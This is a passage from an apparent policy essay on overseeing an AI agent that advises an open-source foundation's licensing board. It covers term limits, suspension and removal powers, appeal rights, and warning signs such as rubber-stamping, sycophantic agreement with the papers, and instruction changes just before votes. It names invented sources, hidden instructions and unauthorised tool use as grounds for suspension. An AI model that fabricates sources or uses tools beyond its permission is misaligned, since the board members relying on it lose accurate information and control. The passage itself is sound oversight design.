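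The appointment should end after 12 months unless the human members renew it. Apache's new officer has no fixed term, which is common for a person the board can question and replace. An AI agent is easier to leave in place out of habit, particularly once staff have built their work around it. With an expiry date, someone must make the case for keeping it. Before deciding whether to renew, the members should compare the agent's opinions with the lawyers' findings, count the hours it saved and the hours members spent checking it, and ask whether a cheaper tool could do the same work.

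The chair should be able to suspend the agent immediately, and a simple majority of the human members should be able to remove it without giving a reason. Suspension should be automatic after an invented source, a hidden instruction, an attempt to use a tool without permission, or an insurer's refusal to cover decisions that involve the agent. After a suspension, the board should review past decisions that relied on the same faulty output, because removing the agent doesn't correct them.

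When the board refuses a request, the applicant should receive written reasons and the name of a person they can appeal to. That person should have taken no part in the decision and should read the original papers before the agent's opinion. A right to reapply would also be useful. Under the Agentic AI Foundation's rules for new projects, a rejected project receives reasons and can apply again after three months if it has made tangible progress. For a licence exception, the foundation could allow a new request as soon as the facts change.

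### Signs that the arrangement is failing

A sudden drop in discussion is an early warning. If the board used to spend 20 minutes on a licence exception and now spends two, the agent may have made the papers clearer, or the members may have stopped reading them. The chair can find out which by asking a member to explain the decision without looking at the agent's opinion. A member who can't has become the weak final arbiter that Fedora's critics described.

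The minutes can reveal the same problem. Reasons that repeat the agent's wording month after month suggest that nobody is writing them, much as Apache's repeated "significant dent" suggested that nobody had updated the report. Software can easily measure the overlap, but a person should read the passages because standard licence conditions will recur anyway.

An agent that never disagrees should also worry the board. It may just be following the recommendations in the papers, and then it adds cost and only the appearance of scrutiny. The foundation can test this by giving the agent a few papers with the recommendation reversed. If the agent's opinion reverses too, the board should stop treating that opinion as a second view.

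Successful appeals are better evidence of harm. If the appeal reviewer overturned one of 40 refusals in the year before the agent joined and six of 40 in the year after, the foundation should suspend the agent and examine all six. With numbers this small, though, a rise from one to two could easily be chance.

The most serious warning sign is a change to the agent's instructions shortly before a contested vote. The change may be innocent, such as correcting an error in the list of approved licences. But it could also have determined the agent's opinion, so the board should find out who asked for the change and vote without considering that opinion.
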